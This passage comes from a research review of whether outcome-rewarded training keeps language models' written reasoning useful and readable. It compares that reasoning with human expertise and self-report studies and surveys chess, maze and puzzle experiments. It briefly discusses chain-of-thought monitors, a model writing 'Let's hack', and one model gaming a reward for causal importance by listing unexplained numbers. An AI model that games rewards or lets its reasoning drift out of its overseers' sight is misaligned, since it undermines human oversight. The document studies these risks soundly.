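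Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the tokens of standard transformers as readable, but like Korbak and colleagues they warn that this could change if developers greatly scale up reasoning training. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of reinforcement learning out of their measure, even when that training makes a chain of thought illegible. So the argument from depth is strong evidence that models will write out and use intermediate steps on long enough problems, but not that people will be able to read them.

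### A reward for answers can improve the working

A person who practices long multiplication tends to write less as she improves, but DeepSeek-AI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's chains of thought grew longer during training as its answers improved, even though the reward did not depend on length. The company took the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason.

There is a plausible reason for a reward to favor extra steps even when the network has enough layers to do without them. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat answering a question as choosing one of N possible answers. They estimate the error of a direct answer as

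c × N^(2/d) × D^(−1/d)

Here c is a constant, D is the number of training examples, and d is roughly the number of independent ways the inputs vary. If the model reaches its answer through a series of smaller choices, the errors from those choices add up instead.

Suppose d is 4, so that the error grows with the square root of the number of options. Choosing directly among 10,000 answers gives √10,000 = 100 units of error. Choosing the answer's four digits one at a time, with ten options each, gives 4 × √10 ≈ 12.6 units. Steps can also increase the error. With four possible answers, a direct choice gives √4 = 2 units, while two choices between two options give 2 × √2 ≈ 2.8.

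In the earlier example of a ten-step chain, every written step only added a risk of error, but here a step can also make the next choice easier. The formulas are upper limits on error under simplifying assumptions, so they are a guide to when steps should help but can't predict a particular model's accuracy.

They also suggest that practice need not make direct answers the better option, because more training examples reduce both error rates by the same factor. Suppose a model gets 40% of its direct answers wrong and 5% of its step-by-step answers. With 10,000 times as many examples, the error rates would fall to 4% and 0.5%. Direct answers would still be wrong eight times as often, but the gap would shrink from 35 percentage points to 3.5. Under the length penalty described earlier, with γ at 0.001, about 35 extra tokens would cancel the remaining advantage of step-by-step answers.

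Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, observed how an outcome reward affects a model's written reasoning. They pretrained language models on human chess games, then taught them to write out several possible lines of play before choosing a move. In the last stage, the models solved puzzles and received a reward of 1 only if every move they played was correct, with no reward for the lines they considered.

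Because these lines consisted of chess moves, the researchers could grade each move with Stockfish, a strong chess program. As training went on, both of the models they followed, with 20 million and 50 million parameters, considered better moves for themselves and predicted better replies for their opponents. Their lines included the correct move more often, and they became more likely to play the best of the moves they had considered. They also considered somewhat more alternatives, unlike the chess master who sees a move without talking it through.

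After training, the models searched more widely but no further ahead, and they still had trouble finding long solutions. On hard puzzles, training made the models more likely to choose correct moves they had almost never chosen before, but it also made some wrong moves more likely.

Someone who expects compilation can answer that a model's written working may improve even if the model no longer needs it. A model that becomes better at chess will probably write better moves everywhere, including in lines that no longer affect its choice. Similarly, a child who has memorized 4 + 3 = 7 may also count on her fingers more accurately than before. These traces were also in chess notation, so they can't show whether English reasoning would have stayed readable.

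The growth of R1-Zero's chains during training is even weaker evidence. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that it may come from how the training divides reward among tokens. If the penalty for a wrong answer is split equally, each token in a wrong 1,000-token response gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a wrong 100-token response. Training then discourages long wrong responses less than short ones. It also favors short correct responses over long ones, so the pull toward length should be strongest on questions the model usually gets wrong.

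The growth in chain length may also be temporary. Singh and colleagues reported that chains lengthened, then shortened once accuracy had leveled off. A model that is still improving on hard problems may not have reached the point where its chains start to shorten, much as someone learning long multiplication writes more when she first learns to carry.

The most direct counterexample comes from *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), which trained transformers from scratch to find paths through 30 × 30 mazes. Before giving a path, the network wrote out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, listing the cells it considered and their estimated distances. A program could check whether each step was legal. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to improve the networks' answers.

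After reinforcement learning, a network trained on mazes without loops solved 90% of mazes, up from 80%, and about 98% of its correct paths still came with a valid record, compared with 97% before. For a network trained on cave-like mazes, the share solved rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of correct paths with a valid record fell from 81% to 43%. Before reinforcement learning, this second network solved 46 of every 100 mazes with a valid record and 11 without one. Afterward, it solved 39 with a valid record and 50 without.

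The check is strict, since one illegal operation invalidates the whole record. Even so, an outcome reward can improve a model's answers while its working gets worse. In the chess study, the models' candidate moves improved under a similar reward. Selection for correct answers improves the working only where better working leads to more correct answers.

### Scratch paper and testimony

A tennis player can serve without describing her serve, and a mistaken description afterwards doesn't change where the ball landed. Her account is *testimony* about separate processes in her muscles and brain, which she may not be able to observe.

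A chain of thought is more like scratch paper, because the model reads it back while working toward its answer. He and colleagues make this precise for long calculations. The model produces its answer with one more forward pass over the finished chain. One pass can't do many steps in sequence, so nearly all of those steps must already be in the text.

Kambhampati and colleagues similarly distinguish the tokens a model writes before answering from an explanation it gives afterwards. They note that people use such explanations to teach or persuade, and that these may reveal little about how they reached their conclusions. If an expert's poor description is an explanation given afterwards, it is weak evidence about whether a model's working is accurate. Some experts also keep conscious access to what they do, which further weakens the comparison.

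This is a good reply to the argument that models will misreport their reasoning because experts do, but it doesn't weaken Anderson's theory. The instructions a beginner mutters while she works are also scratch paper, and practice lets her work without them.

A chain can also begin as working and become closer to testimony partway through, if the model settles on its answer early and keeps writing. Ordinary users often see only testimony, because several companies hide the original chain and show a summary. The developers' own monitors may read the original.

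Finally, scratch paper doesn't have to make sense to anyone else. A mathematician may need her notes to complete a proof even if a colleague can't follow them. The objection gives a reason to expect that models will keep using what they write, but no reason to expect that people will be able to understand it.

### The claim that the text was never readable reasoning

Kambhampati and colleagues go further, arguing that readers mistake a resemblance to human reasoning for evidence of how the model reaches its answer. Models learn from human text, so it isn't surprising that they write "aha" or "wait a minute". These phrases may help a model without meaning what a person would mean by them. If so, it makes little sense to ask whether training erodes readable reasoning, because the text was never a reliable record of reasoning.

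Their main evidence is another part of the maze study. Valmeekam and colleagues paired each training maze with the search record of a different maze, but kept the correct path as the answer. These *swapped* records had the right format but described the wrong walls, start and goal, so they should have been useless as instructions for solving the maze.

Networks trained on paths alone solved 10% of mazes without loops. Those trained with correct search records solved 80%, and those trained with swapped records solved 83%. On cave-like mazes, the network trained with correct records solved 56%, and the one trained with swapped records solved 89%. None of the records written by the swapped-record networks were valid, but writing them evidently did not lower their accuracy.

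In a smaller experiment, the researchers varied the proportion of swapped records. As the proportion rose, accuracy first fell and then recovered, and it matched or exceeded its original level when almost every record was wrong. They conclude that consistent records help more than correct ones. The results were largely similar when they fine-tuned a pretrained 8-billion-parameter model in the same three ways.

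Kambhampati and colleagues also report studies of how understandable people find different kinds of trace. DeepSeek-R1's long, meandering chains worked best for training smaller models to answer questions correctly, but human readers rated them the least interpretable of the traces they saw.

These experiments show that working can be useful without being correct, but not that its content never matters. A theorem by He and colleagues suggests an explanation for the maze results. Irrelevant text lets a transformer do more work in parallel but gives it no extra successive steps, so it can replace real working only on tasks that need few such steps. Finding a path through a small grid may well be one of these tasks, and the networks could also carry a little of the work forward with each move they wrote. On the cup puzzle, which needs many successive steps when the list is long, irrelevant text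 reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

A chain of thought can also be informative without being a valid proof. A monitor can use a phrase like "Let's hack" to predict what a model will do next, even if the rest of the reasoning is invalid. The maze networks couldn't write such a phrase, because they had never learned human language and could write only grid coordinates, costs and a few commands.

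If, as the stronger claim holds, readable meaning is a byproduct of imitating human text, then nothing in an outcome reward protects it. Kambhampati and colleagues expect that even this accidental readability may disappear as developers do more outcome-based training. Their prediction is much the same as that of people who expect compilation, though the two groups disagree about what the text was to begin with.

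### Findings that would decide between the two sides

The most useful experiment would follow one model through a long run of training that rewarded only correct answers, with no length penalty or other reward that affected the written reasoning. Researchers would periodically make the model answer without writing out its reasoning and measure how much its accuracy dropped. If practice compiles reasoning, the drop should shrink toward zero on familiar kinds of problem. If outcome rewards preserve useful written reasoning, the drop should stay large even after the model's normal accuracy has leveled off. Most existing studies end too early to tell, or train on a mixture of rewards.

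The choice of problems matters as much as the length of training, because adding a column of numbers has a shallow shortcut and following a long list of cup instructions doesn't. If the argument from depth is right, a model could drop its written steps on the sums but would need to keep them on the cups. A model that kept its steps on both would be evidence against compilation. If it stopped needing them only on the sums, each side would be right about one kind of problem, and overseers would need to know which kind a dangerous plan more closely resembles.

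Readability needs a separate test, such as the one in which Liu and colleagues reworded reasoning chains without changing their meaning. Researchers could repeat it throughout training to see whether and when rewording harms the answers. If rewording does no harm at first but does more as outcome-only training continues, training is eroding readable reasoning. If it harms the answers from the start, Kambhampati and colleagues are closer to the truth, and there was less readable reasoning to lose.

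## What practiced people can and cannot report about their own thinking

Much of the evidence that experts describe their own methods badly doesn't compare them with beginners. If beginners describe their methods just as badly, practice isn't the cause. People may be poor observers of their own minds whatever their skill, or the experimenter may have asked about something nobody could have known.

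### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

Someone who multiplies 47 × 36 while thinking aloud might mutter "forty-two, write two, carry four", which is a *concurrent* report. If she explains later how she did it, she gives a *retrospective* report, and she may recite the method she learned at school even if she didn't use it this time.

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) and later in their book *Protocol Analysis*, the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon worked out when to trust people's reports of their own thinking. In their theory, people can report whatever they are attending to, either at the time or very soon afterwards. Saying it aloud may slow them down, but it doesn't change how they think. Asking them to explain or justify what they are doing is riskier, because they may have to come up with information they weren't using. After a delay, they also have to fill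 in what they have forgotten.

Under this theory, once someone has merged the rules for the units column, as Anderson proposed, the number 42 no longer comes to mind, so she can't mention it while thinking aloud. Her report is shorter but still true. She may say something false, though, if someone asks her to supply the missing step.

Fox, Ericsson and Best tested part of the theory in a 2011 meta-analysis, *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* They combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked while doing a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did (a correlation of −0.03, indistinguishable from zero). People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than the silent groups, so being asked to explain had changed how they worked.

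The meta-analysis supports the claim that thinking aloud doesn't interfere with the task. It can't show that people report everything they think, since someone could leave out half their thoughts and perform just as well.

### What surgeons leave out

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons as they taught a colonoscopy to junior doctors. They asked the surgeons to think aloud and to be as thorough as possible. Each surgeon then described the procedure again from memory, and an interviewer went through the recording with him, asking about his decisions. From the interviews, the researchers drew up a list of 26 essential steps and 14 decisions, and counted how many of them each surgeon had mentioned while teaching:

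| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B | Surgeon C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps for which he said what to do | 61% | 46% | 50% |
| Steps for which he said how to do it | 50% | 30% | 26% |
| Decisions | 43% | 25% | 38% |

The surgeons left out between half and three quarters of the explanations of how to carry out a step, and 57% to 75% of the decisions, such as how hard to push without harming the patient. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers.

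Researchers at the same university found similar rates for an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), three experts teaching the operation omitted on average 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. In *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills for research*, Yates, Feldon and Clark say that experts generally omit about 70% of decisions.

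Sullivan and colleagues concluded that their surgeons had "literally lost access" to the missing steps, but their results don't establish this. They built the list of steps from interviews with the same three surgeons, so at least one of them could describe each step when asked. The list also included getting the patient's consent and checking that the equipment worked. A surgeon who doesn't mention these steps while teaching is unlikely to have forgotten that he does them. Other steps, such as choosing between two tools for removing a growth, come up only with some patients.

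The 2014 study gives a better idea of how much experts can recover. Experts describing the operation from memory mentioned 44% of the steps, which rose to 66% when interviewers questioned them. Some of the missing third may reflect differences in technique rather than failures of recall, because the full list drew on interviews with three other surgeons.

More importantly, neither study included beginners, so the experiments show that experts' explanations are incomplete but not that practice made them so. A student who had learned the operation a week earlier might have left out as much or more.

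### Golfers who forget their putts

In *On the Fragility of Skilled Performance* (2001), Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr asked novices and experienced golfers to describe how to putt in general and how they had made their last putt. The experienced golfers gave more detail than the novices about putting in general, but less about the last putt. On average, novices listed about two more steps about the mechanics of that putt, such as their grip and swing, than the experienced golfers did. Beilock and Carr called this effect *expertise-induced amnesia*. They argued that experienced golfers no longer attend to their movements and so remember little about them.

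An experiment with golfers supports this explanation. In *Expertise, attention, and memory in sensorimotor skill execution*, Beilock, Wierenga and Carr (2002) had golfers putt while listening for particular words. With an ordinary putter, experienced golfers were as accurate as when they only had to putt. They later recognized more of the words than novices did, but remembered less about their putts. The researchers then gave them a putter with an S-shaped shaft and odd weights, which disrupted their usual stroke. With this putter, the same golfers remembered their putts in detail, but they putted less accurately while listening and recognized fewer words. Evidently they could still remember a putt when it needed their attention.

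After the researchers trained a group of novices on the task, the novices' results fell between those of untrained novices and experienced golfers. This is the best evidence that practice itself causes the forgetting, because other differences between people who take up golf and people who don't can't explain this result.

Putting is a physical skill, and mental skills such as multiplication or legal argument might be different. In a master's thesis, *An analysis of expertise-induced amnesia*, Barr (2024) looked for the same effect in chess players, who described the thinking behind moves they had just made. Barr reports that highly skilled players, like the golfers, remembered less about particular moves. But the study had only 30 players, divided between two skill levels and three conditions, or about five per group.

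In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson criticize how Beilock and Carr asked participants to describe their putts. Participants had to imagine that a friend had walked in and write down enough about their last putt for the friend to repeat it. This is a request for instructions, made after the putt. One expert's answer listed looking at the target, taking the putter back, swinging through the ball and looking up, all of which an onlooker could have seen. Participants had also made at least 70 putts before they described one.

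Arsal and colleagues had 52 golfers think aloud. Half were more skilled, with an average handicap of 4, and half less skilled, with an average of 23 (lower is better). The golfers first practiced thinking aloud without explaining themselves. They then made 40 putts from about one or two meters, with each pair of putts from the same spot, and thought aloud during four fifths of them.

The more skilled golfers voiced about 6.0 thoughts per putt, compared with 4.1 for the less skilled golfers. That is nearly 50% more, but they spent only about 20% longer on each putt, so extra time alone doesn't explain the difference. They voiced about twice as many thoughts about strategy, such as the distance and the path the ball should take. The groups didn't differ significantly in thoughts about mechanics, and both averaged fewer than one per putt. The experimenter knew which golfers were more skilled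 and could have encouraged them to talk more, although both groups got the same instructions.

These results rule out the idea that skilled golfers putt without thinking. They don't refute Beilock and Carr's finding, because thinking about a putt differs from remembering it later. The equal numbers of thoughts about mechanics are weaker evidence against automaticity than they seem, because the less skilled golfers had been playing for nearly six years on average and may already have stopped attending to their grip and swing. True beginners might have talked almost entirely about mechanics.

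Repetition may explain part of the disagreement. When the more skilled golfers repeated a putt from the same spot, the number of thoughts they reported fell from 6.3 to 5.6. The less skilled group showed no significant drop. In another experiment, which Arsal and colleagues discuss, John Toner and Aidan Moran asked 18 expert golfers for their thoughts after at least 15 identical putts. The golfers reported only 39 thoughts in total. Experimenters are therefore likely to find less thought if they ask an expert about a putt after many repetitions than if they ask after the first attempt.

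Asking practiced people to describe an automatic skill may also make them worse at it. In *Overthinking skilled motor performance* (2008), more skilled golfers putted worse after describing their putting, while less skilled golfers were unaffected.

### Reasons that turn out to be wrong

People sometimes give false reasons for their choices, which is different from omitting a step. The classic evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% chose the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked whether it could have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

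Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe what causes their judgments, and explain those judgments with common beliefs about what usually influences people, such as the belief that shoppers care how stockings are made. If so, outsiders who knew only the situation should give much the same reasons, and Nisbett and Wilson described several experiments in which outsiders did.

These shoppers had no special practice at judging identical stockings, so people can be wrong about their reasons without any compiled skill. Ericsson and Simon replied that the shoppers had probably never attended to the stockings' position and so had nothing accurate to report about it, and that asking why they had chosen one pair invited them to guess.

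Research on professional judgment comes closer to the question of practice. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, had two stockbrokers rate how much various stocks were likely to grow, using 11 facts about each company. The simplest way to model such ratings is a weighted sum:

rating = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁

Each x is one of the facts, such as the trend in earnings, and each w is the weight the broker gives it. With enough ratings, a researcher can estimate the weights statistically. The broker can also state his own weights, and the match between the two sets measures his *self-insight*. Both brokers also gave some facts more or less weight depending on others, which a simple sum leaves out.

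Paul Slovic, Dan Fleissner and Scott Bauman later studied a larger group of 13 stockbrokers and five finance students. They reported in 1972 that the longer a broker had been in the business, the less accurately he described how much weight he gave each factor. This is the most direct evidence that practice makes people worse at giving their reasons.

This evidence is also very limited, because in a group of 13 even a correlation of 0.5 would fail the usual test of statistical significance. Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman, in *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, asked readers to treat the experiment as an illustration of a method because their sample was limited. More experienced people also tend to be older and to have trained in an earlier period, so time on the job may not be what mattered.

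Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, point out a further problem with much of the research from the 1970s and 1980s, which assumed that everyone combined all the information in a weighted sum. Many people take shortcuts, such as looking at one attribute and ignoring the rest. If a researcher fits the wrong model to people's choices, an accurate description of how they chose can look like poor self-insight. If the older stockbrokers used more shortcuts or combinations than the younger ones, they could have seemed less insightful without being so.

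Morris and colleagues tried to avoid this mistake. In three of their studies, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch, each described by nine attributes. They then stated how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used certain shortcuts. The researchers fitted several models of choice to each person's decisions and compared the best-fitting model with what the person had said. A weighted sum of the attributes was the best model for only 40% of participants.

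People's stated weights matched the estimated ones well. The average correlation was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. About half of the participants in the studies of homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. After the researchers described the experiment with homes to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average.

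Morris and colleagues tested whether participants were only guessing from their own behavior by showing each person's choices to an observer. They paid the observers, but not the participants, for accuracy. The observers' correlations were still lower, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This suggests that people knew something about their own decisions that an outsider couldn't work out from watching them, contrary to what Nisbett and Wilson would have expected.

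Participants were less accurate about their overall method. Between 35% and 47% described their combination of shortcuts entirely correctly, compared with about 17% expected by chance. The researchers had also told them beforehand to pay attention to how they chose, which people rarely do when choosing a home.

These results are compatible with those of the stocking study. A person can know that she cares more about a kitchen than about traffic noise without noticing that she favors whatever is on the right. Morris and colleagues asked only about attributes they had shown participants, so they didn't test for influences that nobody had noticed.

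They also measured participants' experience with the kind of choice they were making, and it didn't predict accuracy. Renting a few homes isn't comparable to 20 years of trading stocks, so this doesn't settle whether professional practice harms self-insight. But the evidence that practice leads people to give wrong reasons currently comes mainly from 13 stockbrokers.

### Skill that arrives before the words

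In Anderson's account, a learner begins with instructions she can state and gradually stops needing them. But people sometimes learn to do something before they can say what they are doing.

In *Conscious and Unconscious Strategy Discoveries* (1998), Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave 31 German second-graders problems such as 18 + 24 − 24 over several sessions. At first, the children added and then subtracted, which was slow. Later they noticed that the last two numbers cancel out. After each problem, the researchers asked the child how she had solved it.

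If a child answered within about four seconds but said she had done the sums, Siegler and Stern concluded that she had used the shortcut unknowingly, because children of that age can't calculate that fast. Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut unknowingly before they first reported it. Among those who practiced only on problems where the shortcut worked, most could report it within about five more problems.

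The children's reports were wrong for a while, then became accurate with more practice. The researchers inferred awareness from what the children were willing to say, so a few may have known about the shortcut earlier but kept quiet because they thought it was cheating. Either way, the gap between the children's skill and their reports came from how quickly they discovered the shortcut, not from long practice making them lose an explanation they once had.

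Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent found a more lasting gap in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (1984). Participants ran an imaginary sugar factory on a computer. They chose the number of workers each time and tried to keep production at a target level. Without telling them, the computer calculated production as

output = 2 × workers − previous output + chance

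Output was in thousands of tons, workers were in hundreds, and the chance term was −1, 0 or 1. Suppose the factory has just produced 7,000 tons and the target is 9,000. Leaving chance aside, 800 workers will reach it, since 2 × 8 − 7 = 9. But if the manager keeps 800 workers, production falls to 7,000 tons, since 2 × 8 − 9 = 7. She now needs 900 workers to stay on target.

With practice, participants became better at controlling the factory, but not at answering written questions about how it would respond. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. The instruction helped them run the factory only when they also had to talk while practicing. The people who controlled the factory best tended to answer the questions slightly worse.

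Nobody had told these participants the formula, and they had had only a short time to work it out, so they never had an explanation to lose. Their results therefore don't prove that practiced people don't know what they are doing. The participants may not have been following any general rule either. Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey concluded in *Role of Specific Instances in Controlling a Dynamic System* (1995) that people in the sugar factory mostly repeated what had worked in similar situations, much like Logan's participants when they remembered answers. Someone who has learned that way may do badly on questions about how the factory works in general, yet still be able to say what she did the last time output was 7,000 tons.

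### Knowledge that experts pack away

An experienced doctor can often recognize a disease without working through what is happening in the patient's body. In *On the Role of Biomedical Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning by Experts, Intermediates and Novices* (1992), Henny Boshuizen and Henk Schmidt studied what happens to the biology that doctors learn as students. They had medical students and experienced doctors think aloud about a patient's case. The doctors referred to biology less than the students did, and reasoned mostly from symptoms and circumstances to a diagnosis.

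Boshuizen and Schmidt proposed that the doctors had *encapsulated* the biology through experience, rather than forgotten it or found it useless for diagnosis. For example, a chain of facts about how alcohol damages the pancreas, and how the damage causes pain, becomes attached to the single clinical idea of "alcoholic pancreatitis". The doctor can reason with that idea and recall the details when she needs them.

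To test this, they also asked participants to explain the disease process after working on the case. The doctors gave more thorough biological explanations than the students, although they had mentioned less biology while they were thinking, so they hadn't forgotten it. But an explanation given afterwards can't show that the doctors used any of that biology to make the diagnosis. They may have spelled out the knowledge that had led them to the answer, or they may have recognized the disease from similar patients and then recalled a textbook account of it.

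In *Expert-Novice Differences in Memory*, medical students, residents and experienced internists read case histories and made diagnoses, then tried to recall the cases with and without prompts and to recognize details from them. The students consistently did better than the internists. The study concludes that experts don't store cases in a compressed form, and that the internists didn't do worse simply because they said less in free recall.

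This can be reconciled with Boshuizen and Schmidt because the two studies measured different things. Doctors can know well how a disease works and still forget what a particular patient's notes contained. Similarly, the golfers knew more than novices about how to putt but remembered less about the putt they had just made.

Ericsson doubted that experts let their skills become fully automatic. He and Walter Kintsch argued in 1995 that people are content to stop thinking about everyday tasks such as tying shoelaces once they do them well enough. Experts want to keep improving, so they have to notice what they are doing in order to change it. They also develop ways of storing information about the task in long-term memory and retrieving it quickly, so they can keep more of it available than a beginner can.

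In *Thought in Action* (2016), the philosopher and former ballet dancer Barbara Montero argues against the popular view that experts do best when they "just do it" without thinking. In experiments where attention spoils an expert's performance, the experimenter often chooses what the expert attends to. An experienced golfer may putt badly when made to monitor one part of her swing, since she wouldn't normally choose to think about that part. Toner and Moran's golfers, however, putted no worse when they consciously corrected a flaw they had picked themselves.

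Both arguments fit the results from thinking aloud, in which better golfers talked more about strategy, but they are less convincing for the small movements that make up a swing. Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain suggested a compromise in 2016, that skilled people give little attention to the parts of a task that stay much the same and more to the parts that change. An experienced driver rarely thinks about how to press the brake but does think about the traffic ahead.

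On this evidence, practice mainly damages people's reports of how they carried out a familiar routine on a particular occasion. They stop attending to its steps, so they can't mention them at the time or remember them later. They usually keep their general knowledge of the skill and can still say what they are planning, especially when a task is difficult or new. People readily invent false reasons even without practice, and there is little sign that practice causes this. Practice therefore seems to leave gaps in what people can report, and they are most likely to give a false account when someone later asks them to fill those gaps.

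## Whether answers stop depending on the written steps

An experimenter can easily stop a language model's chain of thought partway, ask for the answer, and compare it with the answer the model gives after the full chain, which isn't possible with a surgeon's thoughts during an operation. If outcome-only training compiles reasoning as practice does, the model should need less and less of its chain to reach the same answer as training proceeds.

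### Forty kinds of puzzle, with a reward only for the answer

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They started mainly from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model trained to follow instructions but not yet trained with outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning. They chose 40 kinds of puzzle from ReasoningGym, a collection that a program can generate and mark, and avoided kinds that the model already solved reliably or never solved. They trained on 20,000 examples of each kind. The model wrote up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning and then an answer, and was rewarded only for the answer.

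They measured causal importance by making the model answer early. Suppose the chain has T tokens, and let p_k be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer if it has to stop after the first k of them. Then

causal importance = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T

JS is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has two outcomes, "this answer" and "any other answer", so the calculation is short:

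JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. With logarithms to base 2, JS runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones.

Suppose we stop a model early, midway and at the end of its chain as it works out 47 × 36, and it gives 1692 probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. The divergences from the final prediction, using base-2 logarithms, are 0.531, 0.147 and 0, which average 0.23. If the probability had been high from the start, at 85%, 90% and 90%, the average would be about 0.001. Yu and colleagues don't state which base they used; natural logarithms would turn 0.23 into 0.16.

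Their other measure, *sufficiency*, is closer to legibility. They deleted the final answer from the chain and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, which had to follow the reasoning to an answer, once with the original question and once without it:

sufficiency = 1 if the two answers agree, and 0 if they don't

A chain of reasoning can pass this test with steps missing. A chain may also fail because it never repeats the numbers in the question, even though a monitor that can see the question could follow every step.

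After training, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 kinds of puzzle, and it ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

Two kinds of puzzle illustrate the difference. In one, the model had to find the point where the three altitudes of a triangle meet, and in its chains it worked out slopes, then the equations of lines, then where the lines crossed. In the other, it had to apply a list of operations to a grid of numbers, such as deleting a column or reflecting the grid. On the grid puzzles, accuracy could improve while the chain shrank to a plan that listed the operations without showing the grid after any of them. The geometry example is doubtful, however, because according to an appendix both measures fell on those puzzles for the same model, and the chain ended up as little more than an instruction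 to use the formula.

Yu and colleagues then trained the model again on the same puzzles, this time making it answer without writing any reasoning. On puzzles where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote out their reasoning were on average about 5 points less accurate than those that answered directly. On puzzles where either measure had ended high, writing out the reasoning gave an 18-point advantage. So on the first group of puzzles, the model did at least as well without the written steps, which roughly meets the condition for compilation. The models that wrote out their reasoning kept doing so because their instructions told them to reason first. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on number-placement puzzles called futoshiki ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from those instructions.

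The pattern varied with model size and task difficulty. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, causal importance and sufficiency both ended low on most puzzles. With a 7-billion-parameter model, sufficiency generally rose, but causal importance still ended near zero on some puzzles. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Accuracy rose 45 points, from 11% to 56%, so a 50-point gain is not a strict threshold.

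The written reasoning can still be wrong when scores rise. One MATH problem is to find the area of the region above y = |x| and below y = 3 − |x|, a tilted square with an area of 4.5. The trained model's chain instead describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which has the same area.

### Compiled, or idle from the start?

These results count as compilation only if the model first needed its written steps and then stopped needing them. Some of the falls in causal importance may fit that description. But puzzles that started with low scores tended to end with low scores. The rank correlation between starting and final scores, which would be 1 if the order of the puzzles never changed, was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. On eight puzzles that ended near zero, causal importance had averaged only about 0.1 before training, so it had little room to fall.

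The starting scores may be somewhat too low. A chain that raises an answer's probability from 0.1% to 5% makes that answer fifty times as likely, but the divergence is only about 0.02. An untrained model that still spreads its probability over many answers after reasoning will therefore score low even if the reasoning helped.

The models that answered directly are better evidence against compilation. They learned these puzzles about as well without ever writing a step, so the model did not have to begin with written steps, unlike Anderson's learner, who begins with stated instructions. A closer human parallel is the people who learned to control production in the imaginary sugar factory without ever having a rule they could state.

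As a first remedy, Yu and colleagues collected step-by-step explanations for the eight puzzles from a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, and fine-tuned the small model to write similar reasoning, without training it on the answers. Then they ran the same outcome-only reinforcement learning as before. Without the explanations, causal importance fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 and sufficiency from 0.2 to below 0.1. With 64 explanations, causal importance rose to about 0.4 and sufficiency to about 0.65. Even two or eight explanations helped. Accuracy, which had stalled at about 30%, reached 50% or more in the runs with the most explanations. Because the reward was unchanged, these results also suggest that the effect of outcome-only training depends heavily on whether the model can write useful steps when that training begins.

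*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It analyzes a simplified model that picks one of several skills at each step. If the correct steps have a consistent advantage in reaching the right answer, training on outcomes provably finds the right sequence. If they don't, training can settle on a worse sequence, and which one may depend on the starting model.

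*The Weight of Silence* (2026) also describes a model whose reasoning steps contributed little to its answers, and reinforcement learning had not caused this. The model plays chess and "thinks" in internal vectors instead of words. Replacing these vectors with a fixed vector or random noise barely hurt its performance, both before and after reinforcement learning.

Yu and colleagues' second remedy was to pay for better chains directly, by adding either measure to the reward:

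reward = correctness + weight × (causal importance or sufficiency)

A weight of 1 worked best. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. The researchers worried that a model might raise its sufficiency by repeating the question, but the gains remained when they removed such repetition before scoring. Causal importance seems easier to game, since a model can score well by making up steps and then following them. One model rewarded this way listed about forty unexplained numbers before concluding that a string of zeros and ones needs 557 swaps. Its answer may well depend on that text even though the text doesn't solve the problem.

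### Studies in which the steps came to matter more

The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, published versions from successive stages of its training, so the model can be compared before and after each stage. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on addition. The first was trained on example responses, the second was also trained on preferences between responses, and the third was then trained further with reinforcement learning that rewarded outcomes.

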